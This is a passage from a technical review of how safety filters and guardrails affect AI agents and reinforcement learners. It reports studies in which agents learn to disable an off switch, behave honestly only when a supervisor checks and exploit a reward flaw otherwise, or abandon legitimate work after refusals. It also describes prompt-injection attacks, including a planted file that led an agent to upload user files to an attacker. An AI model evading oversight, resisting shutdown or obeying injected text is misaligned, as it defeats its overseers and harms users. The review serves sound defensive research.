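| Prevented a harm, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented a harm, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, nothing else changed | 25 |
| New harm | 6 |
| New harm and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules prevented a harm in 129 runs and introduced a new one in 7. Abnormal behaviour appeared only without the rules in 41 tasks and only with them in 3. The main drawback was unnecessary caution. In 58 runs the agent skipped or abandoned legitimate work that it could safely have done, often because it stopped after the provoking step. It never did this without the rules.

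The reviewers could see which runs used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. The unguided agent already misbehaved in most runs and would not have done exactly the same thing twice, so some of the seven new harms and some of the 129 benefits would probably have appeared by chance if it had run again.

### Removing a tool in advance

A guardrail can also prevent an action by removing the tool before the agent asks for it. The agent then has no refusal to react to and plans with the tools that remain. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. When the agent proposes a call, a model predicts the resulting state and identifies which tools could cause harm from there. The system hides those tools from the agent at the next step. If the proposed call would itself lead to an unsafe state, the system refuses it.

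In their example, a user wants to check a computer's performance from a laptop. An agent with full administrator tools turns off the firewall, which makes the connection work but exposes the machine. Without the firewall tool, the agent opens one port for the monitoring program and tells the user. The redirection is benign because a better option exists and the agent finds it. If the only remaining tool had published the data on a public website, removing the firewall tool might have led to a worse outcome.

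Wang and colleagues found that a guardrail can stop an agent's dangerous actions without getting it to follow the safe procedure. On their benchmark of 112 requests that tempt agents to acquire excessive access, GPT-4o-mini avoided the dangerous action in 37 percent of cases without a guardrail and 92 percent with SafeMCP. It followed the expected safe procedure in 17 percent of cases without a guardrail and 35 percent with SafeMCP. Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard model, prevented every dangerous action, but the agent followed the safe procedure in only 5 percent of cases.

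On the harmless requests in AgentHarm, another benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.79 without a guardrail and 0.76 with SafeMCP. With guard models that ended the run as soon as they detected something unsafe, most scores were between 0.15 and 0.60. This suggests that redirecting an agent lets it complete more harmless work than stopping it does. But SafeMCP also assesses risk differently from the other guardrails, and Wang and colleagues did not test it without tool removal, so its higher score may come partly from better risk assessment.

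The SafeMCP comparison on ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tools, has the weakness that Ray's proof identifies. SafeMCP was tested on a running agent, but most of the rival guardrails were tested on recordings of an agent that had run without any guardrail. Those rivals' scores therefore don't reflect anything, good or bad, that the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

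In these experiments, two guardrails prevented far more harms than they may have created. Ray's stricter guardrail prevented 34 and may have created 5, while Dai and Wang's rules prevented 129 and may have created 7. Chance may explain some of the created harms. The lighter guardrail prevented 29 and may have created 22, so a guardrail can also change many outcomes with little or no net benefit.

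Counting harms gives each one the same weight. If the seven new harms in Dai and Wang's runs were on average more than 18 times as bad as those the rules prevented, the rules did more harm than good. Nothing suggests that they were, but Dai and Wang did not rate severity. A few new harms matter much more if the agent can delete a company's backups than if it edits a test repository.

Lost work was more common than new harm, and it probably matters more in practice than in these experiments, which contain so many attacks. In the AttriGuard study, the agent reached 101 authorized outcomes in the 140 runs without conflicting text when the guardrail was off and 87 when it was on, a loss of 10 percentage points with no attack to prevent. If conflicting text appeared in 1 percent of 10,000 tasks, then at the study's rates AttriGuard would prevent about 21 unauthorized outcomes and lose about 980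 authorized ones.

That would be worthwhile if an unauthorized outcome were at least 46 times as bad as losing an authorized one. A payment to a thief might easily be that bad, while an unwanted calendar invitation would not. The estimate is rough because it comes from 14 tasks, but the lost work grows with ordinary use, while the benefit grows only with the number of attacks.

The agents in most of these studies were also small or old by late 2026. A more capable agent might understand a refusal better and return to the user's goal more often, but it might also find more ways around the refusal, including some that nobody had thought to forbid.

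## Does learning under a filter change what an agent learns?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as it can over time.

The steering described in the third section lasts only as long as the filter keeps blocking actions. But if the agent is still learning, the blocking can change its policy, and that change can remain after the filter is removed.

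Refusals affect learning because the agent never experiences the consequences of a refused action, and it may or may not get a signal that a refusal took place. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. If the shield lists the safe actions in advance, the agent never proposes the others and learns nothing about them. If the shield replaces unsafe proposals, the designer has to decide whether to record a penalty for the original proposal or the reward that the replacement earned. Recording the replacement's reward gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

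Leaving refused runs out of the training data doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose half of a drone's flights through a narrow gap would succeed and earn a reward of 10, and half would crash and earn −20. If a filter refuses exactly the flights that would crash, and the designer drops those from the data, every remaining flight through the gap has a reward of 10. Without the filter, the average reward would be −5.

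### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying boxes in is more important, but when it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Because trips outside then often end without a reward, the robot may learn to stay inside. A more capable agent might learn to disable the shutdown button.

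"Safely Interruptible Agents" is about how to build an agent that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In the paper's model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving". A filter's refusal fits this model as a one-step interruption that makes the agent take the default action.

Let h be the agent's history up to step t, including all the interruptions. Let V*(h) be the most reward the agent could expect from then on without further interruptions, and V(h) what its learned policy would earn under the same assumption. The agent is safely interruptible if

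V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as t → ∞

for every rule about when to interrupt and every policy that the interruption imposes. (A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time goes to zero.)

However, some interruptions have to fail, because an agent that can never complete an action can't learn what the action is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore an interruption with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule they prove sufficient, this probability can be 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, or 1 percent after 10,000 visits. In another, it can be 1/log t, which is still 7 percent after a million steps. These failure rates may be acceptable if the robot only gets wet, but not if the filter is meant to prevent fatal accidents.

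### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate a little towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

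Here γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best action in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action taken there, even if a filter imposed it.

For example, suppose a robot can make a delivery through a tunnel, for a reward of 8, or across a yard. In the yard it can carry on, for a reward of 10, but half the time a filter blocks this and the robot takes the default action, which is to turn back, for a reward of 2. To keep the numbers simple, let γ be 1 and ignore exploration.

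If the robot records turning back as the action it took, both algorithms correctly learn that carrying on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2. Q-learning then values the earlier decision to enter the yard at 10, the better of the two, while Sarsa values it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

| Learner | Learned value of the yard | Route | Average reward with the filter | Reward once the filter is gone |
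|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | yard | 6 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 6 | tunnel | 8 | 8 |
| Q-learning, recording proposals | 6 | tunnel | 8 | 8 |

Blocking actions in the yard therefore changes the Sarsa robot's choice at the entrance, where the filter never blocks anything. This happens whenever the filter blocks more than a quarter of the robot's attempts to carry on.

In the last row, the robot records the action it proposed instead of the one that took effect. In its records, "carry on" then sometimes earns 10 and sometimes 2, so Q-learning avoids the yard as well. Whether refusals affect what an algorithm learns therefore depends partly on which action is recorded, and an algorithm that is otherwise unaffected will be affected if the training program stores only proposals and rewards.

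Which learner does better depends on the reason for the refusals. If the filter is permanent, Sarsa's choice is right, because the tunnel earns more. If the refusals come from temporary supervision or are mistakes, Q-learning's choice is right.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to compute its update target using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. They also prove the weaker property for a modified version of an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe in this sense. This question matters for language models because developers commonly train them with such methods.

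### Learning to get around the filter

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. One case is a filter that blocks some actions and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, as in the resampling formula.

They find that learners respond in three ways. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa ignore the filter. Ordinary Sarsa takes later refusals into account and seeks states where the filter interferes less, although under some filters it has no stable solution. Methods that try out whole policies and keep whatever earns the most reward can also seek such states, and can learn to make their policies look acceptable to the filter.

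In the paper's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either setting, it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Honest | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

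Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. An evolution strategy, which searches over whole policies, learned to behave honestly in the simulation but exploit the flaw when in reality. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt call the low-scoring Q-learning agent arguably preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

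In a second test, a supervisor could stop an agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa mostly left it alone. These environments are tiny, but Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a more realistic filter based on machine learning.

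### When the best policy survives

Two theorems give conditions under which a filter doesn't prevent an agent from learning the best policy, but they mean different things by "best".

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when an agent under a supervisor can still learn the policy that would be best for the task if there were no supervisor. As before, the supervisor's decisions can depend on the agent's history. Chen proves that the agent can do so if and only if the permitted behaviour "covers" the environment. This means that the agent can try every action in every state before the goal, though the supervisor may permit an action only after some of the paths to that state.

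Chen's examples use a 4 × 4 grid. If the rule is "never move right twice in a row", the condition holds. An agent that has just moved right into a square can't move right again, but it can arrive in the same square from below and then move right. If the rule is "move right only immediately after moving down", the condition fails. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right there.

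The theorem assumes that the supervisor can block any action. Checking the condition in advance also requires a known, deterministic environment. The condition itself is a bigger restriction, because it fails if the supervisor always blocks some action in some state. Most safety rules do this, such as a rule against ever deleting the backups. Rules about order or timing are more likely to meet the condition.

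Chen also assumes an update rule that finds the right values once the agent can try everything. Q-learning is such a rule, but the Sarsa robot tried everything in the yard and still came to prefer the tunnel.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, aim for the best policy among those that never cause a failure. Their filter is "perfect": it replaces an action with a safe one exactly when the action could take the system out of its safe set. They treat the filter as part of the environment and prove three things:

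- The agent stays safe throughout training.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
- A policy that is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy.

The last result is plausible because a perfect filter never blocks a safe action. The agent can still follow any safe policy, and nothing it proposes can earn more reward than the best safe policy.

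The theorem also requires that training start in a safe state and that the environment, rewards and filter stay the same over time. It can apply to a block-only filter only if the filter's default action is always safe, as stopping is for a slow robot that can stop at any time.

Few real filters are perfect. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact computation doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and their test environments have more than 40 observation dimensions, so they used neural networks to approximate the filter for a simulated car. One version allowed an action only if a simulated fallback could still bring the car safely to a stop. It had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. A version that relied only on the network's safety estimate had some violations,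 but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

Language-model guardrails are much further from meeting the assumptions, because they miss some harmful actions and block some safe ones. Blocking safe actions can prevent the agent from learning the best safe policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues add two conditions for convergence under a shield. The agent must observe the shield's internal state whenever that state affects the shield's decisions, and the rule for choosing replacement actions must not change over time. An operator who keeps adjusting a guardrail during training breaks the second condition.

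### What happens when the filter is removed

Training with a filter often speeds up learning, because the agent spends less time on failures. Brorholt and colleagues report better policies for the same amount of training, and in Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank example, both Q-learning and Sarsa reached the best policy much sooner with a filter. But an agent trained this way may come to depend on the filter.

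Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The filters replaced unsafe actions with safe ones. In the docking tasks, the filters enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. The table shows how often agents succeeded, for one type of filter and one learning algorithm, PPO. Each row averages ten agents, each tested 100 times.

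| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Even within the same row of the results table, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed that started its training. Dependence was clearest in two-dimensional docking without a penalty. Those agents probably had no reason to slow down by themselves, since the filter did it for them.

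Agents trained without a filter but penalized for each violation were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. This method requires real violations during training, so it suits simulations better than physical spacecraft.

Depending on the filter does no harm if the filter stays on, and it can be useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Agents trained without a shield needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as agents with one. The shield made long waits safe, and the reward alone could not produce the same behaviour.

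Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem, which *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) calls "chattering". The controller repeatedly chooses actions that would break a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them, so the system moves in inefficient jerks. In the paper's tests on a small drone, training with the filter reduced chattering and improved final performance.

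### Does penalizing refusals help?

In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, penalties made agents less likely to depend on the filter. In two-dimensional docking, removing the filter lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points for agents trained with a penalty and by 58 for those trained without one. But the penalty also lowered success with the filter on, from 92 to 73 percent. Hamilton and colleagues did not test how the size of the penalty affects these results.

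Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results from a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction, which penalizes a slightly unsafe action less than a very unsafe one. A refusal has no magnitude that could scale the penalty this way, but a designer could use a guardrail's risk score instead, if the score is accurate enough.

Penalties can also make the result worse. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent found the best path only with a shield that gave no penalties and let it submit three ranked actions at a time. Every version with penalties settled on a worse path.

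Avoiding dependence on the filter conflicts with safe interruptibility. A penalty reduces dependence by making the agent learn from refusals, while safe interruptibility requires that it not learn from them. I think the right choice depends mostly on how accurate the filter is. If the filter refuses only dangerous actions, a penalty teaches the agent to avoid actions that really are dangerous. If a faulty sensor causes the filter to refuse carrying on in the yard, a penalty teaches the agent to avoid a good route. An agent can also avoid the penalty by finding dangerous actions that the filter misses.

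### Steering a learner on purpose

None of these studies tests whether someone could deliberately teach an agent a preference by choosing which actions to block. Chen comes closest, suggesting that a teacher who knows the environment could use the theorem to guide a student by restricting its actions.

The robot example suggests that a simple learner would be easy to steer this way. Someone who wants the Sarsa robot to use the tunnel only has to refuse more than a quarter of its attempts to carry on through the yard. Once the robot prefers the tunnel, it rarely enters the yard, so the filter refuses few actions and its refusal rate looks harmless.

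The preference would also last for a while after the filter is removed. Suppose the robot then values the yard at 6, still tries it on 1 percent of trips, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 10 after each visit. The estimate will pass 8 after seven visits, or about 700 trips. If the robot has stopped exploring, it will keep using the tunnel indefinitely.

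## How can a filter be built and tested so that its refusals do less harm?

A filter can stall a task, lead the agent to retry with a worse action, or block an action that would have prevented harm. These failures need different remedies, and each remedy has a drawback.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The task can no longer finish | Compute the filter from a model of the workflow | Somebody has to write the model and keep it accurate |
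| The agent keeps proposing refused actions | Refuse earlier, before the agent gets into that state | The filter refuses some harmless actions |
| Doing nothing leads to harm | Let the filter choose a recovery action | The filter can choose badly |
| The filter refuses a protective action | Exempt that action from refusal | The agent or an attacker can abuse it |
| The agent doesn't know what was wrong | Explain the refusal | An attacker learns about the rules too |
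| The filter can't judge the action | Ask a person | People are slow and approve too much |

### Approvals that the agent spends

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies supervisory control theory to language-model agents. Its main example is an agent that releases software by planning a patch, running tests and a security scan, asking a person for approval, and deploying. The risk is that an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent reads, telling it to deploy immediately.

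Gu and Zhu model the workflow as a Petri net, which consists of places that hold marks and transitions that add and remove them. (These marks have nothing to do with the marked states of earlier sections.) Each action is a transition, and it can happen only if certain places hold enough marks. When a person approves a release, a mark appears in the "approved" place, and deploying removes it. If that place starts empty, then at every moment

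number of deployments ≤ number of approvals

A stored "approved" flag doesn't guarantee this, because the agent could use it twice. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the release the person approved, so the agent can't use the approval for a different one.

The filter runs a tool call only if the call corresponds to a transition, a validator accepts its arguments, the necessary marks are present, and the supervisor permits it. The last two conditions depend on the transition and the marks, so a persuasive instruction can't influence them.

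In a simulation with a scripted agent, this filter allowed no unauthorized deployments, even when half the agent's proposals came from an injected instruction. The agent finished every task, though the filter refused legitimate actions about 1.5 times per run because the agent proposed them too early. Unlike the scripted agent, a real one might give up after a refusal.

Gu and Zhu compute the supervisor by the same kind of repeated deletion as in the second section, so finishing stays possible from every remaining state. The supervisor keeps the system inside this remaining set, which they call a fixed point.

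"Finishing" here includes stopping without acting and handing the task to a person, so the supervisor guarantees that the agent can always end its run properly, but not that it can always complete the task.

The safety proof applies to the net. It carries over to the real system under four assumptions:

- The net's initial state matches reality. This fails if the net starts with an approval that nobody gave.
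- Every real step matches the step that the net records. This fails if the software records the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy.
- The forbidden states include everything unsafe. This fails if the designer forgot to include leaked passwords.
- Nothing bypasses the filter. This fails if the agent can deploy directly from a command line, or if nobody tells the filter that an incident has frozen all releases.

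A designer can largely prevent direct deployment by running the agent in a sandbox and keeping passwords out of its reach. Unreported incidents are harder to deal with, because the filter can't react to an event it never receives.

The net also doesn't judge whether the arguments of a permitted action are malicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that exploited a similar gap. A network filter checked only the destination of an agent's requests, and it allowed Anthropic's own servers because the product needs to contact them. A planted file gave the agent an attacker's access key and got it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers.

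### When a stricter filter refuses less

A language-model agent must call the model again each time it makes another proposal after a refusal. Gu and Zhu therefore measure how much a filter hinders the agent by the expected number of calls or refusals. The most permissive safe filter can be far worse by this measure than a stricter one.

In the first example, an agent can go directly to its goal or enter a room first. It proposes the room with probability a and the direct route with probability 1−a. In the room, it proposes an unsafe action with probability b and the exit, which leads to the goal, with probability 1−b.

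The most permissive filter lets the agent enter, because the room itself is safe, and refuses only the unsafe action. The first call always succeeds. If the agent enters the room, it then needs 1/(1−b) calls on average to propose the exit, so the expected total is

1 + a/(1−b)

A stricter filter blocks the agent from entering. The agent then chooses again until it proposes the direct route, which takes 1/(1−a) calls on average. The table shows the results when a is 50 percent.

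| Chance of proposing the unsafe action (b) | Calls with the most permissive filter | Calls with the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 2 |
| 99% | 51 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 501 | 2 |

The stricter filter needs fewer calls whenever b is greater than a, and the ratio between the two filters' call counts has no upper limit. An injected instruction that repeatedly prompts the unsafe action could push b close to 1. If the operator allows at most 20 calls and b is 99 percent, the agent runs out of calls in 41 percent of runs with the permissive filter and in about one in a million with the stricter one.

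Gu and Zhu derive a general rule for such cases. When every call costs the same, the filter should refuse an otherwise safe action if the agent would need more calls, on average, from the resulting state than from its current one. Like Ray's rule for when to refuse, this rule accounts for what the agent does later.

The filter needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A wrong estimate can't make the filter unsafe, because the rule only adds refusals to an already safe supervisor, but it can waste many calls. Suppose the designer estimates a at 50 percent and b at 99 percent, when the true values are 99 percent and 1 percent. The filter then keeps the agent out of the room, so the agent needs 100 calls instead of 2.

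The calculation also assumes that the agent draws from the same distribution after every refusal, which real agents often don't.

### What the release agent needs

For the release agent, the forbidden outcome is a new version going live during a freeze. In one variant of the model, once the agent starts a rollout, it finishes by itself and the filter can't stop it, but an incident can freeze releases before it finishes. Every safe filter therefore has to block the agent from starting any rollout, so the agent never deploys anything.

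The problem is worse if the filter also can't control test results and human approvals, which it usually can't. A person might then grant an approval that the agent could never use, and no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

Gu and Zhu remedy this by splitting the deployment process into two phases, so that the new version waits in a staging area until the agent publishes it. The supervisor can block publication during a freeze, and the agent can then abort the rollout or wait until the freeze ends.

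Gu and Zhu also ask whether the filter should require the tests and the security scan to run in a fixed order. At first, the agent proposes the tests with probability 42.5 percent, the scan with the same probability, and something unusable the remaining 15 percent of the time. If the scan runs first, the agent then proposes the tests 85 percent of the time. If the tests run first, it then proposes deploying too early with probability h, perhaps because of an injected instruction, and otherwise proposes the scan.

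Suppose the agent proposes the tests first. If the filter allows them, the agent will need 1/(1−h) further calls on average to run the scan. If the filter refuses, the agent needs 1/0.425 calls to propose the scan and then 1/0.85 calls to propose the tests. Refusing is better when

1/(1−h) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85

This is true when h is above 43/60 (about 72 percent). The filter should then make the agent run the scan first, even though running the tests first breaks no rule. When h is 90 percent, early requests to deploy add about 4.4 refusals per run with the most permissive filter and 1.2 with this one. When h is 98 percent, they add 24.4 with the most permissive filter and still 1.2 with this one.

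### Filters that choose a recovery action

Better-placed refusals don't help when doing nothing leads to harm. Pandya and colleagues therefore built ReGuard, a guardrail that can also take over. For each proposed action, it estimates the smallest margin by which the agent would avoid failure if the action went ahead and ReGuard then kept the agent as far from failure as it could. If the margin is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with a recovery action.

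ReGuard is a language model with one billion parameters that learns these estimates by trial and error in a simulator. If action a leads from situation z to z′, and ℓ′ is the distance to failure after the action, it learns to satisfy

Q(z, a) = (1−γ)ℓ′ + γ · min(ℓ′, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′))

The minimum is needed because a safe position now is of little use if failure is unavoidable later. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, lets standard learning methods work. The same estimates determine when ReGuard intervenes and what it does, so it learns to intervene while its own recovery can still succeed.

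In the driving test, the simulated car moves at constant speed, and the model can only steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows what happened when each system did all the steering.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
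| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

In another test, a language model played a human driver, and ReGuard gave advice when it predicted that the driver's choice would lead to failure. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and its failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. ReGuard intervened at 62 percent of steps. The reference controller supplied the correct steering choice, so the test measured ReGuard's ability to persuade the driver but not its ability to choose a recovery.

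The shopping test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard got seven of them under budget, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o also got seven under budget without special training.

Such a filter is no longer block-only, and it can cause a crash on a path that the agent would never have taken. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, and they found that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. It identified only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery would fail.

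Whether this risk is worth taking depends on the default action. A recovery that fails 19 percent of the time is worth using if refusing would certainly cause a crash, but not if refusing would leave the car safely parked. The filter should therefore take over only when refusing would be unsafe. A simple, fixed recovery such as braking to a stop is easier to test than a learned one.

A filter can also suggest a recovery and leave the decision to the agent. The guardrail in *LEANGUARD* comes with a program that searches for a small change to make a refused call acceptable. If 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget have been spent and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program might suggest 40. It returns a suggestion only with a computer-checked proof that the policy permits the revised call.

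The program could repair the call in 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs would send a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only after the experiments, so no agent received a suggestion. The proof doesn't show that the user wants the changed call, so the agent may still have to ask.

### Actions that the filter never refuses

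A designer can exempt certain protective actions from the filter, such as stopping, rolling back an update or alerting a person. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a filter for robots that refuses whatever the user's signed mission doesn't authorize, except for a few actions permitted in advance, including stopping, releasing force, retreating and calling for help.

Designers should make such exemptions explicit, because a filter that minimises expected penalties may not preserve them. In Gu and Zhu's model, aborting a rollout normally carries no extra penalty. If the designer sets a penalty for aborting that exceeds the combined penalty for about 6.3 refusals, the filter with the lowest expected penalty blocks the agent from aborting. Blocking the abort is safe in the model, where the new version can wait until the freeze ends, but it would not be safe if the unfinished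 rollout were already causing damage.

A designer can use supervisory control theory to check whether an exemption is too broad. The designer labels the protective action as uncontrollable, so that no supervisor can disable it, and recomputes the supervisor. The computation deletes every state in which the action could lead to a forbidden state. If too few states remain, the exemption is too broad. For example, exempting an aircraft's thrust reversers would delete every state in which the aircraft is flying.

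Attackers can also exploit exempt actions. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that false warnings can keep a robot stopped. An attacker could similarly use a rollback to restore a version with a known security flaw, or send so many alerts that nobody notices the real one. Suppose a false alert wastes $5 of someone's time, and missing a real one costs $50,000. A single alert is then worth sending if it has at least a 0.01 percent chance of being real, but 2,000 false alerts a day would cost $10,000 and probably cause people to miss any real ones.

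Exemptions from the filter are safer when they are narrow. For example, always allowing an agent to "return to the last approved version" is safer than always allowing it to "run any rollback command", and an alert with a fixed format is harder to misuse than one with free text. Combining repeated alerts about the same event is better than refusing alerts beyond a daily limit, because an attacker could use up the limit before a real emergency.

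A stop also has to take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines how agent software handles approvals, cancellations and time limits. Rejecting an email after it has gone out does nothing, so these controls protect the user only if no action that needs approval runs while the agent is paused or after someone has cancelled the run.

The agent can also have the option to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes instructions that let an agent quit at any time, and a stricter version that tells it to quit if it can't rule out harm from any action it might take next. Quitting is a good action to exempt from the filter when the unfinished task can wait, but not when the agent is steering a car.

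### Explaining a refusal

Explaining a refusal reduces its harm when the agent could easily fix the problem. The guardrail in *LEANGUARD* returns the rule that the call broke and a hint about how to fix it, such as asking the customer for confirmation. With these explanations, agents seem to have recovered about half of the tasks they lost because of the guardrail, though the improvement could be due to chance.

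Explaining a refusal works best when the rule is precise and the agent can act on the explanation. An explanation can't help if the filter has misjudged the action, and it may lead the agent to a harmful action that the filter misses. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that returning the violation to a robot's planner preserves more useful work than ending the task, but adds delay and can still lead to an unsafe plan after several attempts.

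*OSGuard* limits this risk by allowing only two retries. The limit prevents endless loops, but it doesn't make the third proposal any safer.

Explaining refusals also creates a security risk. Gu and Zhu keep the list of permitted actions from the agent, partly because an attacker who controls the agent's instructions could use it to get around the filter. Even an unexplained refusal lets an attacker learn something by trying an action and seeing the response. A reasonable compromise is to state what the user or agent has to supply, such as a confirmation, without revealing risk scores or thresholds.

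### Asking a person

A person can correct a wrong refusal and may have information that the filter lacks. But people who receive many approval requests soon stop reading them carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier refused it 89 percent of the time. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code.

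The testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If a filter referred its refusals to people as ordinary prompts, they might therefore approve most of the dangerous ones. Including the reason for the refusal in the prompt would probably help, but the experiment didn't test this.

Asking users for approval less often, and about larger decisions, should also help. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, running the agent in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, because the agent could work freely inside it. Anthropic also lets users list the systems they trust, so that the classifier stops refusing routine work there. Users can also set rules that always require a person's approval for particular actions.

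Referring an action to a person doesn't help if the answer comes too late. A filter should do this only if the default action will stay safe until the person answers. If it won't, the filter needs a recovery action to use while it waits.

### When the filter gives no verdict

A filter can crash, lose its connection or time out, and Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause a timeout. The table gives examples of how a designer might set the rule for each kind of action.

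| Action | If the filter gives no verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | allow | reading alone rarely does harm |
| Edit a file with saved versions | allow | the user can restore it |
| Pay an invoice | refuse and ask a person | payments are hard to reverse and can usually wait |
| Delete a backup | refuse | the loss may be permanent |
| Stop a machine that is safe at rest | allow | continuing may be dangerous |
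| Revoke a possibly stolen password | suspend it briefly | both errors can be costly |

In the password case, a weaker, reversible action makes the choice easier. If a brief suspension costs $1,000, instead of the $10,000 in the earlier example, and stops the thief just as well, the threshold for allowing it falls from 4.8 to 0.5 percent. The agent has to propose the suspension, because a block-only filter can't propose actions itself.

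A filter that fails closed has to handle missing data carefully. Suppose a rule forbids changes to orders that have shipped, and the shipping record is missing. A badly written program might treat the order as not shipped and allow the change. The guardrail in *LEANGUARD* treats missing data as an error and refuses the action.

Refusing actions by default interferes little with harmless tasks if the agent rarely needs those actions. When the same guardrail refused all changes to stored data in one test, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. On telecom tasks, which rarely needed such changes, attack success fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent and success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

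A fault in one component also shouldn't stop everything else. Anthropic first ran its Cowork agent entirely inside a virtual machine, and any failure during startup made the product unusable. It then moved the agent outside, so that only code runs inside. If the machine fails, the agent can't run code, but it can still talk to the user and help fix the problem.

### Testing the filter and agent together

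In *OSGuard*, the best guardrail classified 79.9 percent of labelled actions correctly, but when it supervised an agent on 45 complete computer tasks, the results hardly changed.

| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated refusals | – | 2 |

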